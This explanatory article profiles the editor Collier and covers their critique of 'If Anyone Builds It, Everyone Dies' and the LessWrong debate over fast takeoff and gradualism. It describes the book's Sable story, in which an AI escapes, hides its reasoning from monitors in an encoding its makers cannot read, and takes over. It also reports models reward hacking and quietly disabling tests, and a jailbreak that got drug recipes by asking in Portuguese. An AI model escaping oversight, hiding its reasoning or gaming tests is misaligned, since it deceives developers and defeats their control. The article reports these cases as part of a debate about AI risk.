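Collier has also helped Alexander decide which projects to fund through ACX Grants, a program he runs through his blog, Astral Codex Ten. It gives mostly small sums to projects in areas such as medicine, animal welfare and policy. Collier and Misha Gurevich were credited in the blog's announcement of the 2024 results as the two "overall evaluators", separately from the specialists in biology, global health and animals. That year's grants ranged from $1,000 for biology videos to $100,000 for work on a pandemic team at the US drug regulator.

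For the next round, Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) listed Collier and Harri Besceli as evaluators for "Meta" and two other people for forecasting. Alexander did not define "Meta", but it probably covered projects that support other charitable work, such as an effort to build an effective altruist network in India. Collier had banned the related topic of "meta-EA" from *Asterisk*. The volunteer evaluators read shortlisted applications, discussed them with the team and helped settle the final list. That year 654 people or groups applied and 42 received grants. Alexander hasn't published which applications Collier assessed or what they recommended.

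There seems to be no public recording or transcript of Collier discussing AI or forecasting on a podcast or conference panel. Collier's confirmed sessions at community events were about editing. The programme for LessOnline, a 2024 festival for bloggers in Berkeley, lists "The Art of Editing". At Arbor Summer Camp's *Editing workshop*, Collier and Jake Eaton planned to take an unedited piece through *Asterisk*'s usual process and then have participants edit one another's work. According to their workshop biography, Collier was thinking a lot about AI and the future of democracy, but would be happier to be asked about eighteenth-century German academia.

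## What does Collier think about the risk from advanced AI?

Collier thinks that building superintelligent AI could kill everyone, but rejects the claim that it certainly would. Most of what they have published on the subject dates from September 2025, when they reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in *Asterisk* and then defended the review at length on LessWrong.

Collier states their own view most clearly in the LessWrong comments, where they wrote that they would have agreed with the book if it had been called "If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die". They also see "a pretty strong argument that we might be fine" because AI will improve gradually. They gave no probabilities, so it is hard to tell how worried they are compared with other people who take the danger seriously.

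### The book's argument

Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to build a superintelligence. He soon changed his mind, and he and Soares, MIRI's president, now want to stop anyone from building one. They argue that developers grow modern AI systems through training rather than designing them, and so can't choose what goals a system ends up with. They think a superintelligence would have strange goals and would kill everyone, because keeping people alive is not the most efficient way to achieve those goals.

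Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity will get only one try at aligning a superintelligence and will fail, because people rarely solve a hard technical problem without learning from their mistakes.

How much anyone can learn beforehand depends on how AI improves. In a fast takeoff, AI jumps quickly from below human ability to far above it. MIRI has traditionally explained this jump as an intelligence explosion, or "FOOM", in which an AI gets good enough at AI research to improve itself, the improved version is even better at research, and so on. Gradualism is the view that AI will improve continuously enough for work on earlier systems to help people control later ones.

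### The review

In *More Was Possible*, Collier questions the certainty in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Collier argues that anyone sure that every plan for controlling a superintelligence will fail must believe in a sharp break between today's systems and the dangerous one. Without that break, researchers can practise on weaker systems and survive their mistakes. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares gave this break, known as fast takeoff, two sentences in their introduction and never defended it.

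Collier also thought that the evidence so far pointed the other way. AI had improved quickly but had followed fairly predictable scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. Yudkowsky had once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it had already spent years there. Collier concluded that if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, "we'll have more than one shot at the goal".

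Their other main criticism was that Yudkowsky and Soares had not learned enough from the past two decades. In 2008 Yudkowsky expected programmers to write an AI's code by hand, and he was sceptical of neural networks for years afterwards. AI systems turned out to be neural networks, with architectures and training methods different from any he had described, but his conclusion stayed the same. Collier called the thesis "selectively permeable to evidence".

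Scott Alexander and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had both recommended the book to general readers despite disagreeing with parts of it. Collier understood the temptation, since a popular book might get more people to take AI risk seriously, but said that as a rationalist they cared more about whether the arguments were sound. Collier also thought the details mattered in practice because different accounts of the danger lead to different policies. Strict limits on computer chips make most sense if the threat is a single AI that no other system can monitor or counter, and that can improve its own code until the amount of hardware it has hardly matters. Someone who expects several AIs to improve over years has more reason to invest in testing, monitoring and alignment research.

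### One shot or several?

Yudkowsky said in response to an earlier version of the review that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff. Collier added this point to the published text and noted their disagreement.

The fullest reply was Max Harms's *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). Harms is an alignment researcher at MIRI, so he was defending his own organisation's book, though he described himself and some of his colleagues as more optimistic than Yudkowsky. He argued that most of the book's case holds however fast AI advances, because training would still produce alien minds and almost any goal would still give an AI a reason to seek power. He also pointed out that continuous progress need not be slow. *AI 2027*, a near-future scenario that Collier had cited as more moderate than MIRI's, extends existing trends and arrives at an intelligence explosion.

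On whether there would be more than one chance, Harms compared superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have spotted late. Engineers know a lot about spacecraft that is relevant, but they get only one attempt to deflect the asteroid because a miss kills everyone. Similarly, developers might learn a great deal from an AI that tries to take over and fails, but they would still have no experience with one that could succeed.

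Harms is right that these are two separate questions, and Collier's sentence about having more than one shot conflated them. But the asteroid comparison doesn't support the claim that failure is certain. Having only one attempt to deflect an asteroid doesn't mean the attempt must fail. Success would depend on how good the engineers had become, and for AI that depends on how much they can learn from earlier systems.

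Collier conceded part of the point. They had written several drafts that distinguished between FOOM, an intelligence explosion, fast takeoff and other kinds of sudden change, but then "went with the most extreme formulation", which they now agreed was inaccurate. The review now uses "fast takeoff" in places where Harms quoted "intelligence explosion". Collier still made the narrower claim that the book's argument depends on a "pretty radical discontinuity" between the first dangerous AI and its predecessors, whatever causes it. Without that discontinuity, they found MIRI's case perhaps plausible, but not certain.

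A commenter who thanked Collier for this response, presumably Harms, agreed that the book does not show that superintelligence would certainly kill everyone, but thought Collier was faulting it for not being a watertight proof. Collier answered that Yudkowsky and Soares had set that standard by presenting extinction as inevitable. Another commenter pointed out that they mean extinction is inevitable if somebody builds superintelligence soon, not after unprecedented preparation.

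Other commenters debated whether there would be a single decisive attempt. One said there would never be one, and compared AI to genetically enhanced humans, who might take over companies and governments so gradually that no one could name the day "the superhuman" arrived. Developers could then correct mistakes along the way. Another replied that the argument requires only a "sufficiently critical try", with an AI so powerful that losing control of it would mean losing control of the world. A gradualist must then say either that no such system will ever exist or that people will be good enough at alignment to get it right when one does. Collier seems closest to the second answer. They expected the world that builds superintelligence to look quite different from today's, and said Buck Shlegeris had put this well in a review.

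A third commenter doubted that gradual change would leave much room for correction, because long before any AI tried to seize power, society might depend on AI too heavily to stop using it. This is a serious problem for gradualism, since people could become dependent during the same time that slow change gives them to learn.

In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Zvi Mowshowitz compared Collier's review to "arguing with a phantom" because the book explicitly does not rely on FOOM or on there being only one AI. He called it the most disappointing review given *Asterisk*'s usual standards. He thought even the "slow" progress of recent years was fast enough to leave one real shot, after many warnings that people were ignoring. But he accepted that the years AI was spending between village idiot and Einstein were a major source of hope. He quoted Jeffrey Ladish, who thought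 Collier had misrepresented the authors but was close to a better criticism. AI that is not yet strongly superhuman might help with alignment research, and Yudkowsky's old prediction had left almost no time for that.

### The dispute over Sable

Much of the argument on LessWrong was about a story in the book. In it, a company called Galvanic leaves its new AI, Sable, to think for sixteen hours overnight, and Sable works out how to escape and eventually takes over the world. Harms argued that the story proves Collier wrong, because Sable takes control before anything like an intelligence explosion. Collier answered that Sable nevertheless "wakes up overnight" with a completely new ability and desire to escape.

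A commenter thought that nearly every sentence of Collier's fuller summary was false. Collier had written that Sable develops "neuralese", a way of reasoning in strings of numbers instead of words, but in the book the engineers build it in. The story involves three technical advances, not one. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that earlier models had thought about avoiding retraining, so the idea did not start with Sable.

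Collier admitted that they should have been more specific about neuralese, and pointed out that Sable later develops another way of encoding its thoughts, which its makers did not expect and can't read. A second commenter agreed that Collier had made a factual mistake but thought the corrected version supported the same criticism, since the story still includes a sudden gain in ability that breaks the monitoring tools. Even the first commenter accepted that Sable's success in steering its own training was new.

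In the same comment as the disputed summary, Collier had also asked why the lessons from earlier models wouldn't help to contain Sable if it is only a stronger version of them. The first commenter answered with examples from the book. Companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, but in 2024 users could still get the recipes by asking in Portuguese. The training had suppressed the answer in English without removing the knowledge. An AI could therefore improve smoothly while a safeguard that had always worked suddenly failed.

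That is a good reply, and it makes a steady capability curve less reassuring than Collier suggested. But people did find the Portuguese loophole, and they learned something from it about the next safeguard. Collier complained that Yudkowsky and Soares relied on calling safeguards "shallow" and an AI's abilities "deep" instead of giving evidence. Collier also asked how anyone could recognise a deep solution, and why all the copies of Sable would cooperate throughout the takeover.

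They also questioned whether intelligence alone would be enough for an AI to take over the world. Harms had defined the "it" in the book's title as a misaligned superintelligence capable of doing so. Collier replied that such a system could take over by definition, but that not every misaligned superintelligence would be able to. They called taking over the world a "two-place function", meaning that it depends on both the AI and the world it faces. An AI could outperform every human expert and still fail because people, or people with other AIs, responded well.

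Collier's main example was biology. Sable's plan relies on engineered viruses, and the biologists Collier had consulted were very sceptical that an AI could design them without many slow rounds of real experiments. Collier acknowledged that the biologists might be wrong. This part of the argument does not depend on takeoff speed, since even an AI that became extremely intelligent overnight would have to wait for cultures to grow. It does less to rule out a takeover by an AI willing to wait.

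### What today's systems can show

Yudkowsky and Soares treat the fact that developers grow AI as a reason to expect alien values. Collier thought it might equally be a reason for hope, because developers grow these systems from human writing. One of the book's examples of strangeness was Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that flew into a jealous rage after failing to break up a journalist's marriage. Collier did not think jealousy was very alien, and added that developers had since made such outbursts extremely rare. Collier agreed that the same methods might not work on much more capable systems, but objected that Yudkowsky and Soares had described the problem without mentioning the remedy.

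Harms doubted that anyone knew Sydney's motives, or that it had any. He also denied that developers had solved alignment even for existing models, which still sometimes encouraged users' delusions or quietly disabled software tests instead of passing them. Collier had only claimed that the methods did "a reasonably good job", so their disagreement was partly about how well the methods needed to work.

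Another MIRI employee, speaking personally, objected to Collier's claim that chatbots are sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with people, because this keeps users engaged and so makes money. The employee cited Sharma and colleagues (2023), who tested a related theory, that models learn sycophancy because human raters reward it. If that were the whole explanation, training a model harder to please raters should make it more sycophantic. In one test only one of three kinds of sycophancy increased, and in another two of three did. The model was also already quite sycophantic before that stage of training began. Collier may still be right about the companies' incentives, but that doesn't establish what is going on inside the models.

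On LessWrong, Collier said they could not think of many cases in which developers had failed to align an existing system because the problem was technically too hard. A commenter offered reward hacking as an example, in which a model gets a high score by cheating at its task. Companies had known about it in several models and released them anyway because they couldn't fix it quickly. Collier thought the companies could have fixed it if they had made it a priority.

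### Would limiting chips wreck the economy?

Yudkowsky and Soares want to make it illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Companies use tens of thousands of chips to train a leading model. Collier wrote that mainstream AI safety organisations think the proposal is impossible to implement and would "tank the global economy" if it were implemented.

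Harms asked how it would do that. Eight chips cost more than $200,000, so few individuals would notice the rule. People could keep using the AI they already had. They would miss out on future gains but would not become poorer.

In the LessWrong thread, one commenter estimated that AI accounted for more than a tenth of the S&P 500's value and perhaps a fifth of American economic growth. They expected a ban on further development to cause a market crash and possibly a small recession. Another commenter thought "tank" was a fair word for this but noted that rival plans for slowing AI would have similar costs. Collier's phrase was an exaggeration if it meant lasting ruin, but Harms was too quick to dismiss the damage from a crash.

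What the limits would achieve matters more. If superintelligence is certain to kill everyone, almost any sacrifice to prevent it is justified. Collier told the commenters that once the outcome is uncertain, people have to weigh risks and consider how future AI might itself change the picture. That doesn't rule out strict limits, and an "unacceptably high" chance of extinction could justify ones that demand great sacrifices. Collier has not said which policies they would support instead.

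### Could progress speed up?

Collier's case for gradualism draws on how steadily AI had improved by 2025, but that is weak evidence about what will happen once AI does most AI research. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reprinted a 2026 statement in which employees of the major Western labs said that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating this work. The signatories, who included the chief executive of Anthropic and chief scientists from several companies, found it hard to predict how much automation would speed up progress. The statement makes the feedback loop that Yudkowsky described look less speculative than it did in 2025, but it doesn't support his certainty about how that loop would end.

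### Collier's later writing

Collier does not seem to have published another sustained argument about extinction. In 2026 they wrote instead about what might happen if things go well. *All Work and No Play* (2026), an editors' note Collier signed with Angela Chen, introduced an Asterisk issue on AI and jobs. It mentioned only in passing that some people expect "much bigger problems".

In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, Collier asked how people would live if machines did all the necessary work, assuming that "we're all still alive". Collier feared that relationships would become the main source of meaning, as many writers expect, and looked at three groups whose status did not come mainly from work: courtiers at Versailles, rich women in a Midwestern city in the 1980s, and working-class Italian Americans in 1950s Boston. All three put enormous effort into gossiping, excluding outsiders,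 and punishing anyone who behaved differently. Collier argued that paid work lets people earn respect for what they do rather than who they know.

The essay assumes the kind of continuity Collier defended in the review. They wrote that people exaggerate their ignorance of the future, and that case studies are useful because there is good reason to think the future will resemble the past. Yudkowsky would presumably dispute that for a world with superintelligence. Collier also acknowledged the larger danger, writing that they would "certainly be relieved" if a more relational world turned out to be the worst problem AI caused.
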